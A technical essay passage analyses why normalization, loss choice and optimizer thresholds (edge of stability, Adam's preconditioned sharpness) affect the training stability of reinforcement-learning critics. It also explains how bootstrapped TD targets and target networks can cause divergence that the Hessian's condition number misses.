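The matrix mmᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖m‖². Suppose ‖m‖² is 100 and the differences dᵢ contribute an eigenvalue of 1 in each of 100 other directions. The spectrum then has one outlier at 100, along the direction that raises all the critic's predictions together. Subtracting the batch average from the critic's output turns each gradient into dᵢ, which removes the outlier.

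*The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) proves a version of this for networks with random weights. Without normalization, the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix grows in proportion to the network's width, and its eigenvectors are the average gradients of the outputs. When they subtracted the mean output in three-layer networks, with as many examples as units per layer, the largest eigenvalue stayed roughly constant as the width grew. Gradient descent then worked with larger learning rates, which no longer had to shrink for wider networks. BN also divides by the standard deviation, but this changed the result only by a constant factor.

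However, this mechanism requires BN on the output, and XQC has BN only in its hidden layers. Karakida and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue still grows with width in that case. The derivative of Q with respect to an output weight is the activation of the hidden unit attached to that weight. XQC applies ReLU after BN, so these activations are never negative and their average is above zero. If each unit's signal before ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, its average activation is about 0.4. With 512 units, the output weights alone then contribute 512/(2π), or about 81, to ‖m‖².

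CrossQ's order should remove more of the average gradient, because it puts BN after the activation, so the signals entering the output layer average zero over the batch. Ignoring BN's learned shift, the average output is then the output bias, and ‖m‖² falls to about 1. The cancellation is not exact in practice, because BN averages over an equal mixture of recorded and next state-action pairs, whereas the loss covers only the recorded ones (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024, *CrossQ*). However, Palenicek and colleagues obtained better returns with XQC's order, which lacks this cancellation, so removing the average gradient cannot be the main reason for XQC's good returns.

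### Why outliers slow stochastic gradient descent

The evidence that BN suppresses outliers in trained networks comes mostly from image classifiers. Ghorbani and colleagues added BN to networks without it and removed it from networks that had it, then measured the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. This ratio does not change if all eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, as they do when normalized weights grow. The ratio was consistently higher without BN in a ResNet-32, and the spectra of a VGG network and of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

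They give two reasons why outliers slow training. The first is the familiar limit on the learning rate, and the second is that the gradient concentrates in the outlier directions. In the ResNet-32 without BN, almost all of the gradient's squared length lay in those few directions, and the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the path from the current weights to the final ones. With BN, the gradient was much less concentrated.

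To explain the concentration, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a quadratic loss in which each batch shifts the position of the minimum at random. After many steps, the average squared movement per step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is

2η²λ²s/(2 − ηλ),

where s is the variance of the shift in that direction. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1, equal s, and η = 0.005, the squared movement is about 13,000 times larger along the steep direction. Most of the motion is then noise across the valley.

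On a quadratic loss, though, plain gradient descent treats each eigenvector separately, so noise along a steep direction slows progress along a flat one only if it forces a lower learning rate. With Adam, the noise can slow that progress even at a fixed learning rate. An outlier direction that involves many parameters inflates all their gradients, and Adam then divides their steps by a larger number, which also shrinks the part of each step along the flat directions. Outliers could plausibly slow critics this way, although the experiments on classifiers did not test it.

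The earlier comparison between batch and whole-dataset statistics was meant to test the outlier account. Ghorbani and colleagues predicted that whole-dataset statistics would bring back the outliers and slow training, and both happened. But according to the appendix, to train this version at all, they had to divide the learning rate by 100 and hold it at zero for the first 400 steps so that the statistics could settle. If the version using batch statistics kept its usual learning rate, the reduction alone could account for much of the slowdown.

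Sharpness also does not explain why the learning rate had to be so low, since the largest eigenvalue was about the same in both copies. The experiment is good evidence that the way BN computes its statistics affects the outliers, but weaker evidence that the outliers caused the slow training.

### What differs for layer normalization

Layer normalization (LN) treats each example separately, so it does not remove what all examples have in common, including the average gradient m. Karakida and colleagues prove that with LN in every layer, the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to width. LN also cannot be applied to a scalar critic's output, because subtracting the average of a single number from itself always gives zero.

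This theory does not explain the difference between the BN and LN critics on dog-trot. Both had normalization in the hidden layers, where the theory predicts that the largest eigenvalue grows with width for BN too. The theory also describes networks with random weights, so it cannot explain why the LN critics' outliers grew during training.

One possible explanation lies in the output layer. Before its learned scale and shift, BN gives each unit's signal mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. The signal's average after ReLU is then at most ½, so 512 output weights can contribute at most 128 to ‖m‖². LN allows every state to produce the same hidden signals, so the contribution can reach about 511. Outliers could therefore grow in an LN critic if its features became more alike across states. BN's learned scale and shift could loosen its limit, and the calculation covers only one layer. Measuring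 m at each checkpoint would show whether it accounts for the outliers.

BN and LN also differ in their scale invariance. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) points out that LN cancels a change of scale only if it affects the whole weight matrix equally. BN cancels it for each unit separately, so XQC's four hidden layers have 2,048 independent rescalings that leave the output unchanged, compared with four under LN. These rescalings add directions of zero curvature and affect the size of the optimizer's steps, but they do not explain the absence of outliers.

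### The effective learning rate

In a scale-invariant network, only the direction of the weights affects the output. The effective learning rate measures how fast the optimizer changes that direction. It is η/‖w‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖w‖ for Adam. If the weight norm grows from 1 to 10, the effective rate falls a hundredfold for gradient descent and tenfold for Adam.

The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras each plain gradient step increases ‖w‖² by η²‖∇L‖². *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that in a network with BN but no weight decay, this growth cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* reports that on two dog tasks and a humanoid task, the weight norms of CrossQ's critic grew much faster with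 five updates per environment step than with one.

WN stops this decline by resetting the norm after every update, but it can also raise the effective rate. A 512-by-512 matrix is commonly initialized with entries of variance 1/512, which gives it a norm of about 23. Projecting it to a norm of 1 therefore makes Adam's effective rate about 23 times higher. This may be why cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 helped when WN was added in the same study.

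Palenicek and colleagues recorded the effective rate over all 55 proprioceptive tasks. Without WN, it fell towards zero. With WN and squared error, it grew about tenfold along with the gradient norm, and with WN and cross-entropy, the effective rate and gradient norm both stayed nearly constant. The tenfold growth is puzzling because the paper defines the effective rate as η/‖θ‖, which cannot depend on the gradient once WN has fixed ‖θ‖. The plotted quantity is probably closer to the relative step size in Theorem 1, η‖∇L‖/‖θ‖. That would also explain why the paper reports a higher effective rate for LN than for BN.

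Adam removes most of the effect of a large gradient, but only after a delay. With its usual averaging rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a lasting hundredfold jump in the gradient makes the steps up to 6.6 times longer, and they are still about a quarter longer than before the jump after a thousand updates. An MSE critic's gradient can jump this much whenever its targets move far from its predictions. Cross-entropy makes such jumps less likely by capping the output gradient's norm at √2, but it does not rule them out, because a norm of 0.014 can still grow a hundredfold before it reaches the cap.

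A constant effective learning rate is not always best. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) combined LN with weight projection in Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. On many Atari games, the agent did worse than when its weights could grow. Lowering the learning rate linearly from 0.0000625 to 0.000001 closed the gap, and over 57 games this version outperformed both the unprojected agents and the projected agent with a constant rate. Moving the end of this schedule often shifted the learning curves with it, which suggests that the agent needed a low enough rate to master parts of some games. Normalization can therefore change returns through the effective learning rate, regardless of its effect on κ.

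## Large eigenvalues and unstable training

On a fixed quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges once the sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) exceeds 2/η. The conditioning argument that a critic's large eigenvalues cause instability relies on this rule. The rule holds only partly for neural networks, whose sharpness often rises to 2/η and stays near it while training continues.

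### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. They trained one small network to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the threshold for the sharpness is 200. The loss fell steadily while the sharpness was below 200, but the sharpness kept rising, which they call progressive sharpening. After the sharpness passed 200, the weights swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and the loss spiked about 215 steps after the crossing.

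The loss kept falling, though unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability. On a quadratic, training would have started to diverge instead. When the researchers cut the learning rate of a network at the edge from 2/200 to 2/300, its sharpness immediately began to rise again. The sharpness of a network at the edge therefore depends largely on the learning rate, and we can infer little about the architecture from it.

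Training can be very slow when the learning rate is low enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold. When Cohen and colleagues trained a batch-normalized VGG classifier with an approximation of infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. A learning rate low enough to remain stable at that peak would have needed at least 16,622 steps to finish training, whereas η = 0.16 needed 329. A large eigenvalue can therefore make an optimizer oscillate without slowing training, and batch normalization does not keep a network away from the edge of stability.

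Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the oscillation does not usually end in divergence. Suppose the weights sit a distance x from their average position w̄, along the sharpest direction u. With S for the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The term xSu produces the swings. The last term points towards higher sharpness, so a step against the gradient lowers the sharpness, and lowers it more as the swings grow. A quadratic loss has no such term because its curvature is the same everywhere.

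The two-weight critic from earlier, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², shows the effect. If e is the error w₁w₂ − 1, each gradient descent step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e², so large errors make the two weights closer in size. At a minimum of the loss, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is lowest when the weights are equal.

Suppose gradient descent starts at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.11 with η = 0.025. The sharpness there is about 100, above the threshold of 80. The error starts at 0.1, changes sign at every step and at first grows by half each time. After 14 steps it is about 16, and the loss is 27,000 times its initial value. The error then shrinks, and gradient descent settles at a minimum with a sharpness of about 51.

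Such a spike may do little harm to a classifier, but an agent can act on the critic's wrong values while the spike lasts and store the resulting data in its replay buffer.

### Thresholds for momentum and Adam

Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, m ← βm + ∇L, and steps along it: θ ← θ − ηm. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the error x then follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)xₜ − βxₜ₋₁.

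At the threshold, the error changes sign at every step without changing size, so xₜ₊₁ and xₜ₋₁ both equal −xₜ. Substituting this gives ηλ = 2 + 2β.

Adam uses a running average of gradients instead of a sum. This multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁, which raises the threshold by a factor of 1/(1 − β₁) relative to the sum. At the usual β₁ = 0.9, averaging a gradient that changes sign at every step cancels all but a nineteenth of it, so the threshold is 19 times that of plain gradient descent.

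| Optimizer | Threshold | Value at η = 0.01 | Matrix it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 200 | Hessian |
| With momentum, β = 0.9 | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 | Hessian |
| Adam, β₁ = 0.9 | (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) | 3,800 | preconditioned Hessian |

Adam also divides each parameter's step by that parameter's typical gradient size. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the preconditioned Hessian P⁻¹H replaces H in the stability calculation. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) uses the same condition, with P and H held fixed for the moment. The largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H is called the preconditioned sharpness.

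At a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam's stability threshold for preconditioned curvature is about 127,000. A single parameter with a raw Hessian eigenvalue of 100 can be on either side of that threshold, depending on the typical size of its gradient. If its gradient is typically 0.01, its preconditioned curvature is 10,000 and Adam is stable, but if its gradient is typically 0.0001, its preconditioned curvature is 1,000,000 and Adam is unstable.

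Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that a calculation with a fixed P describes Adam even though P changes during training. When they trained a fully connected network with full-batch Adam, the preconditioned sharpness settled near 38/η at every learning rate they tried, while the raw sharpness usually kept rising.

At a small learning rate, they observed a cycle in which crossing the threshold caused oscillations, the oscillations enlarged the gradients and hence P, and the preconditioned sharpness then fell back below the threshold. At a larger learning rate, the raw sharpness fell as well. Plain gradient descent must move to a flatter region to regain stability, whereas Adam can shorten its steps and continue into sharper regions. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this ability, together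 with the higher threshold from momentum, may explain why Adam is so robust.

This weakens arguments based on the raw Hessian spectrum. Palenicek and colleagues trained their critics with Adam but measured the raw Hessian. The growing outliers of their LN critics could be a sign of instability, or they could be the same rise in raw sharpness that classifiers trained with Adam undergo without becoming unstable. Only the preconditioned spectrum could show which. The learning-rate limit in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* also does not apply to Adam unchanged.

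The edge of stability also complicates the test in which the LN version of XQC did worse at half the learning rate. Halving the rate doubles the sharpness threshold, and if nothing else limited the sharpness, it may have risen to the new threshold. In that case, the result is weaker evidence against overshooting than it would be for a loss with fixed curvature.

### Spikes without sharpening, and instability below the threshold

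Adam can become unstable even when the curvature never changes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows this on the loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent converges on this loss at any learning rate below 2, but Adam's loss fell steadily and then spiked, even at far lower rates. As θ approached zero, its gradients shrank, and so did the average squared gradient v. The effective step size η/√v therefore grew until it reached about 38, the threshold for instability at a curvature of 1.

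Because v is a slow average, it can keep falling for a while after the gradients start to rise, which delays the shorter steps that a larger v would produce. Bai and colleagues found that a brief excess over the threshold causes the ordinary oscillations of the edge of stability, while a sustained excess causes a spike. Lowering Adam's β₂, which makes v adapt faster, reduced the spikes. A critic that has nearly fitted its targets also has small gradients, so in principle its loss could spike in the same way without any change in its Hessian.

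Bai and colleagues also predicted spikes more accurately from the curvature along the gradient than from the largest eigenvalue. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) bases its theory on a similar quantity, active curvature, which is the counterpart of directional sharpness for the preconditioned Hessian. In a batch-normalized ResNet trained on 1,000 images, active curvature stayed near Adam's threshold for most of training, but the preconditioned sharpness could stay well above it, especially without momentum.

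Near the threshold, successive gradients repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions, and averaging the weights over time made the loss curves smoother and often lower. SAC's target network is a moving average of the critic's weights, so it may keep some of the critic's oscillation out of the targets.

*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with small batches can be unstable even when the sharpness of the full loss is below 2/η. Its stability depends on batch sharpness, which is roughly the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies the resulting gap between the sharpness of the full loss and 2/η.

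In 2022, Cohen and colleagues found a similar gap with Adam. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the preconditioned sharpness stayed below 38/η, and smaller batches lowered it further. A critic trained on batches of 256 could therefore be unstable at a sharpness that looks safe.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, separate the network's effect on sharpness from the optimizer's. They trained image classifiers with ten non-adaptive optimizers at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1, and adjusted the rates for how much each optimizer amplifies a steady gradient. With this adjustment, the sharpness before the edge of stability followed nearly the same curve for every optimizer, but the curve differed across their three architectures. The optimizer determined where the edge lay. Progressive sharpening did not always happen, and at low learning rates the sharpness fell.

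If critics behave in the same way, their spectra are most informative about the architecture before they reach the edge of stability, and a fair comparison also requires training the critics with the same learning-rate schedule. Kalra and colleagues found that the preconditioned sharpness of small transformers fell as the learning rate warmed up, held steady at a constant rate, and rose when the rate decayed. They also found progressive sharpening in a 7-billion-parameter language model.

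### DQN and C51 offline and online

In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) looked for the same behavior in critics. They trained DQN and C51 on Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and also trained DQN on Space Invaders. Each network had one convolutional layer and one hidden layer of 128 units. They used SGD with η = 0.01 and batches of 512. The thresholds were therefore 200 without momentum and 360 with momentum of 0.8. DQN used a Huber loss.

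They varied the source of the training data in order to separate the effects of bootstrapping from those of changing data. Three of the four settings were offline, each with a fixed set of a million recorded steps:

- the choices of a trained agent that always took its highest-valued action
- the choices of the same agent with 30% of its actions made random
- the last million steps that the trained agent had collected while it was learning

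In the online setting, each agent learned from its own growing buffer.

| Game and optimizer | DQN offline | DQN online | C51 offline | C51 online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, momentum | reaches the threshold and fluctuates around it | levels off below | often stays below | far above early, later below |
| Breakout, no momentum | reaches it and hovers | levels off below | rises slightly past it, then hovers | far above |
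| Space Invaders, momentum | reaches it and hovers | rises above | not reported | not reported |
| Space Invaders, no momentum | reaches it and hovers | hovers briefly, then rises above | not reported | not reported |

DQN's offline results resemble those of supervised learning, despite the bootstrapped targets. Target network updates changed the sharpness briefly but not its long-term trend. In further full-batch runs on 10,000 recorded steps, DQN again reached the edge of stability with all three datasets, although the pattern later broke down and instabilities increased.

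On Breakout, the online DQN agent's sharpness leveled off below the 2/η threshold, yet its loss became less stable afterward. Batch noise may explain this instability, but it cannot by itself explain why the sharpness stayed below the threshold, because the offline agents used the same batch size and reached it. A mixture of old policies in the data cannot by itself explain this either, since the third offline dataset also had one. The remaining explanation is the effect of the agent's own learning on its data. This effect does not always lower the sharpness, because on Space Invaders the online agent's sharpness rose above the threshold.

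Online C51's sharpness exceeded the threshold by orders of magnitude on Breakout. C51 was also harder to train than DQN, and momentum gave such poor results that Iordan and colleagues used the version without it for their main comparison. This is the clearest case in their study of high sharpness and poor training together. But sharpness in the run with momentum ended below the threshold, so low sharpness late in training does not mean that training went well.

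Cross-entropy makes this combination possible. Suppose a critic has two possible returns, a target probability of ½ for each, and a single weight w that sets the difference between the two logits to 100w. At the best weight, 0, the curvature is 2,500, far above the threshold of 200 at η = 0.01. The gradient's magnitude never exceeds 50, so no step is longer than 0.5. Starting from w = 0.25, gradient descent alternates between 0.25 and −0.25 indefinitely, with a loss of about 12.5 compared with a minimum of 0.69. The bounded gradient prevents divergence, but training still fails, and the Hessian measured at either point is almost zero.

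The rewards in Iordan and colleagues' study did not follow the sharpness closely. DQN's sharpness reached the threshold both on data from the purely greedy agent and on data with 30% random actions, but DQN earned far higher returns on the latter. The greedy data probably covered too few situations for the new agent to cope with its own mistakes. More generally, the loss became less stable when the sharpness reached the threshold, but the reward did not always reflect this. This counts against a simple link from unstable minimization of the critic loss to low returns.

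The study tests a small network on two small games and uses Adam only to train the agent that supplied the offline data. Iordan and colleagues call for work with Adam and on a wider range of environments.

### The conflict over cross-entropy

C51's very large eigenvalues seem to contradict the finding by Palenicek and colleagues that CE critics are better conditioned than MSE critics. The two experiments had little in common:

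| | Iordan and colleagues | Palenicek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | MinAtar Breakout | dog-trot |
| Optimizer | SGD, η = 0.01 | Adam, η = 0.0003 |
| Loss compared with CE | Huber | squared error |
| Normalization | none | BN, LN or none, with or without WN |
| Main comparison | sharpness against the threshold | κ, sharpness and kurtosis between designs |

Part of the conflict may arise because the largest eigenvalue and the condition number κ measure different things. A critic with eigenvalues of 1,000 and 100 is sharper than one with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.01, but has a κ of 10 rather than 1,000. This difference cannot fully explain the conflict, because Palenicek and colleagues also found that designs whose largest eigenvalue was smaller tended to earn higher returns, and their best design used a CE loss.

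The Huber loss is a more important difference. It caps the output gradient at 1, so DQN already had the bounded gradient that Palenicek and colleagues use to explain the advantage of cross-entropy, whose cap is √2. For errors larger than 1, the second derivative of the Huber loss is also zero, so those recorded steps add nothing to the Gauss-Newton term. This could explain why DQN's sharpness stayed moderate on Breakout, but not why C51's rose so high.

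The optimizer might explain why C51 trained poorly. Iordan and colleagues trained both DQN and C51 with a learning rate of 0.01, which may have been too high for C51 because the two losses have different scales. Adam largely cancels out the overall scale of the loss, so it might have trained the same C51 network well despite a large raw eigenvalue.

Normalization could contribute too, since the best CE critic on dog-trot also had BN and WN. The CE critic with neither is the closest counterpart to Iordan and colleagues' C51 network, but it still differs in task and optimizer. Palenicek and colleagues also averaged their measurements over training, which could hide an early peak. With momentum, C51's sharpness was extreme early in training and later fell below the threshold.

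To separate most of these explanations, one could repeat the online Breakout experiment with three losses (squared error, Huber and cross-entropy), under SGD and Adam, and with and without BN. Each of the twelve combinations would need its own tuned learning rate and enough seeds to compare returns. Raw sharpness, preconditioned sharpness, curvature along the update and a robust substitute for κ should all be measured on the same fixed batches, often enough to catch an early peak.

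If C51 learned well with Adam and its preconditioned sharpness stayed near or below 38/η, the optimizer would explain the conflict, even if the raw sharpness remained very large. If C51's sharpness fell only with BN, the benefit would come from combining cross-entropy with BN, not from cross-entropy alone. If the squared-error critic were even sharper than C51 relative to its threshold under the same optimizer, the two sets of results would be compatible, and DQN's moderate sharpness on Breakout would probably be due to the Huber loss. Running the same losses and optimizers in a SAC critic on dog-trot would then show whether the explanation depends on the task.

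## What the Hessian leaves out: the bootstrapped target

The stability thresholds for gradient descent and Adam assume a loss with fixed targets. The fixed-target Hessian does not include the effect of a critic's updates on its targets, so a critic can diverge even when its Hessian has a condition number κ of 1.

### The update Jacobian

For one recorded step, write Q for Q(s, a) and Q′ for Q(s′, a′). Without a target network, temporal-difference (TD) learning repeats

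θ ← θ − ηg(θ), where g(θ) = (Q − r − γQ′)∇Q.

This is the gradient of ½(y − Q)² with the target y = r + γQ′ treated as a constant, although y changes at every step. Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning*, call such updates semi-gradient. Differentiating g with the product rule, and this time including Q′, gives the update Jacobian:

M = ∇Q∇Qᵀ + (Q − y)∇²Q − γ∇Q∇Q′ᵀ = H − γ∇Q∇Q′ᵀ.

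*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) uses the same split with the opposite sign. For a batch, each term is an average over the recorded steps.

The extra term is the product of two different gradients, so M is generally not symmetric. The derivative of a gradient is always symmetric, so the TD update can't be the gradient of any loss, as Liu and Olshevsky (2020) note in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*.

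A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, but M can have complex ones. Near a solution, each update multiplies the error in the parameters by I − ηM. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue a + bi, the error shrinks only if

a > 0 and η < 2a/(a² + b²).

*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) derives this limit for linear critics. If b = 0, the limit is the usual 2/λ. An imaginary part makes the error oscillate and lowers the limit, while a negative real part makes training diverge at every learning rate.

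M can have complex eigenvalues even when the value function is a table of three values, for three states that follow one another in a cycle. If every update includes all three steps and sums their losses, H is the identity matrix, and gradient descent with η = 1 should remove the whole error in one step. But at γ = 0.9, M has eigenvalues 0.1 and 1.45 ± 0.78i. Each update with η = 1 passes every state's error to the state before it and shrinks it by a tenth, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes 44 updates.

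An asymmetric M is harmless for a linear critic trained on-policy, meaning on data with the state frequencies of the policy it evaluates. Liu and Olshevsky explain this by splitting M into its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric remainder. The remainder moves the parameters at right angles to the error, neither towards the solution nor away from it. On on-policy data, the symmetric part is the matrix of the quadratic

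(1 − γ) × (average squared error) + γ × (half the average squared change in error between successive states),

where the errors are differences from the values TD learning converges to. Neither term can be negative, so M has no eigenvalue with a negative real part. In the three-state cycle, an equal error in every state makes the second term zero, which leaves the small eigenvalue 1 − γ = 0.1.

The argument fails for neural networks. Fellows and colleagues point out that the term (Q − y)∇²Q can outweigh the others even on-policy. This term is also part of H, so the fixed-target spectrum would at least show it as negative curvature, but would not show anything that comes from Q′.

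### A critic with κ = 1 that diverges

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a small example of divergence devised by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. A critic with a single weight w gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so w = 0 is exactly right. The critic trains only on the step from the first state to the second.

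With the target fixed, the loss is ½(y − w)². Its Hessian is the number 1, so κ = 1 and gradient descent should be stable at any learning rate below 2. But the target is y = 2γw, and the actual update is

w ← w + η(2γw − w) = [1 + η(2γ − 1)]w.

The update Jacobian is 1 − 2γ, which is negative for any γ above ½. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update. Lowering the learning rate slows the growth but does not stop it.

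Whether w diverges also depends on the data. Suppose the second state leads back to itself. Training on that step pulls w towards zero and adds 4(1 − γ) to the update Jacobian. At γ = 0.99 this is 0.04, while the step from the first state adds −0.98. To keep w from diverging, the critic would need more than 24 updates on the second state for each update on the first. An agent that follows the policy collects such data because it stays in the second state, but a replay buffer may hold a different mixture. κ is 1 in every case because there is only one weight.

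For a linear critic trained on a single step, the only eigenvalue of M that can be nonzero is

‖∇Q‖² − γ∇Q·∇Q′.

Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, point out that values can grow exponentially if this quantity stays negative, and that successive states often have similar gradients. But the quantity can be negative only if ∇Q′ is longer than ∇Q, as in the example, where ∇Q′ is 2 and ∇Q is 1. The gradients for the output weights are the final hidden features, so normalizing those features to equal length would prevent this kind of divergence in the output layer, at least on a single step. Normalization could therefore stabilize a critic without improving κ.

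In practice, value estimates often grow too large but rarely without limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 Atari games. The true values could not exceed 100, because rewards were at most 1 and γ was 0.99. The estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, and much less often when a target network supplied the next-state values. Many estimates passed a million, but they typically fell back below 100, and no run diverged without bound. In the two-state example, the values also grow at first and then converge to zero if the critic learns an offset u as well and predicts w(1 + u) and w(2 + u).

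Wang and Ueda made DQN diverge on Space Invaders by randomly discarding half of the recorded steps. The critic then had to bootstrap from some states whose values it never trained on directly.

### What a target network changes

Suppose a target network with weight w̄ supplies the second state's value in the two-state example, and the critic trains to convergence before each refresh. The critic reaches w = 2γw̄, where its loss is zero. The refresh then copies w into w̄, so each refresh multiplies w by 2γ, which is 1.98 at γ = 0.99. Over 1,000 updates at η = 0.1, w grows 1.98-fold with one refresh, compared with more than 10⁴⁰-fold without a target network. With a moving-average target network that mixes in 0.1% of the critic's weights per step, w also diverges, doubling roughly every 700 steps.

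To generalize this, let C be the average of γ∇Q∇Q′ᵀ, so that M = H − C. If the critic is linear, H is invertible, and each regression is solved fully, then each refresh multiplies the error by F = H⁻¹C. The error shrinks to zero only if all eigenvalues of F are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

Wu and colleagues show that, for linear critics, plain TD learning and full refits solve the same equations with different preconditioners. Plain TD learning multiplies its updates by the constant η, and full refits multiply them by H⁻¹. Taking k gradient steps per refresh is in between. The two methods can disagree about stability in either direction, as these small critics show at γ = 0.99:

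| Critic | κ of H | Eigenvalues of M | Eigenvalues of F | Plain TD | Full refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| values w and 2w | 1 | −0.98 | 1.98 | diverges | diverge |
| values w and −2w | 1 | 2.98 | −1.98 | converges | diverge |
| weights u and v | 100 | −0.96, −0.01 | 0, 0 | diverges | converge |
| same, with v rescaled | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | converges | converge |

In the second row, the target network causes the divergence. At η = 0.1, this critic converges with up to 10 steps per refresh and diverges with 11 or more. A slow moving average would avoid this divergence, because mixing 0.1% of −1.98w̄ into w̄ shrinks w̄.

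The critic in the third row trains on two transitions with no reward. On the first, its value is u and its target is 2u + 2v. On the second, its value is 0.1v and its target is −0.2(u + v). The first full refit changes (u, v) to (2u + 2v, −2u − 2v). These entries sum to zero, so the second refit gives the correct answer, (0, 0). Plain TD learning, however, diverges from almost any starting point.

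In the last row, the critic replaces the weight v with z = v/10. It can represent the same values, but κ falls from 100 to 1 and plain TD learning converges. In this example, TD learning is unstable whenever the curvature along the first weight is more than three times that along the second. Conditioning can therefore determine whether a critic diverges, but only because F was already stable.

Fellows and colleagues showed the benefit of a target network on the seven-state counterexample from 1995. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the critic diverged when they refreshed the targets every 1, 5 or 10 steps, and converged when they waited 500 steps or more between refreshes.

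They also prove that nonlinear critics converge to a neighborhood of the solution if there are enough steps per refresh, full refits contract the error, and the Hessian's eigenvalues all stay positive. The number of steps needed depends on the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. With η = 0.1 and the other constants from one of their illustrations, their formula requires 28 steps if λ_min is 1 and about 2,750 if it is 0.01. A worse κ therefore requires less frequent refreshes if the largest eigenvalue is held fixed. Most neural critics violate the assumption of positive eigenvalues, although regularization can restore it.

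Regularization can also make F itself stable. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* combines a target network with weight decay and proves that several otherwise divergent linear algorithms then converge. In the two-state example, adding ½μw² to the loss changes the growth factor per refresh to 2γ/(1 + μ), so at γ = 0.99 the critic converges if μ exceeds 0.98, which is almost as large as the curvature of the loss. The penalty does no harm here because the correct weight is zero, but in general it shifts the solution.

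### Passing a reward along a chain

The condition number κ can fail to reflect other problems besides divergence. Suppose an agent passes through N states in a fixed order and receives a reward of 1 for leaving the last. With γ = 1, the correct value of every state is 1. The critic is a table that stores each value as a separate parameter.

One way to learn the values is to minimize the squared TD errors by changing both Q and Q′. This method is called residual gradient. It is ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss, so it converges at a low enough learning rate, even in the two-state example. But it can be very slow. Wang and Ueda add the square of the first state's value to the loss to get a Hessian with a simple formula for its eigenvalues:

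λₖ = 4 − 4cos(kπ/(N + 1)), for k = 1, …, N.

Dividing the largest by the smallest gives

κ = [1 + cos(π/(N + 1))] / [1 − cos(π/(N + 1))],

which grows roughly as N². The flattest directions change neighbouring values by almost the same amount, which barely affects the differences between them. The added term makes the problem easier by tying down the first value, so κ is about four times higher without it.

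| | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| κ of the squared Bellman error, with the added term | 48 | 4,130 |
| κ without the added term | 175 | 16,400 |
| Gradient steps to cut the error a hundredfold, without the added term | about 400 | about 38,000 |
| κ of the fixed-target Hessian | 1 | 1 |
| Target refreshes for TD learning to reach the correct values | 10 | 100 |

The gradient steps in the table are for the slowest direction. With fixed targets and equal weight on every state, a single step with η = 1 fits every target. However, if all values start at zero, most targets are wrong at first, and the reward moves back by only one state per refresh, as it did per episode in Murphy's corridor. With 1,000 steps between refreshes, a chain of 100 states takes close to 100,000 steps, and nearly all of them change nothing because the critic has already fitted its targets. Better conditioning can't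 speed this up, but refreshing at every step cuts the total to 100.

Wang and Ueda tested the difference in scaling on a grid world with a cliff, doubling its width and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95. Doubling the width also halves how often each state comes up in training, so they predicted that TD learning would take four times as long and residual gradient eight times as long. The results roughly matched these predictions.

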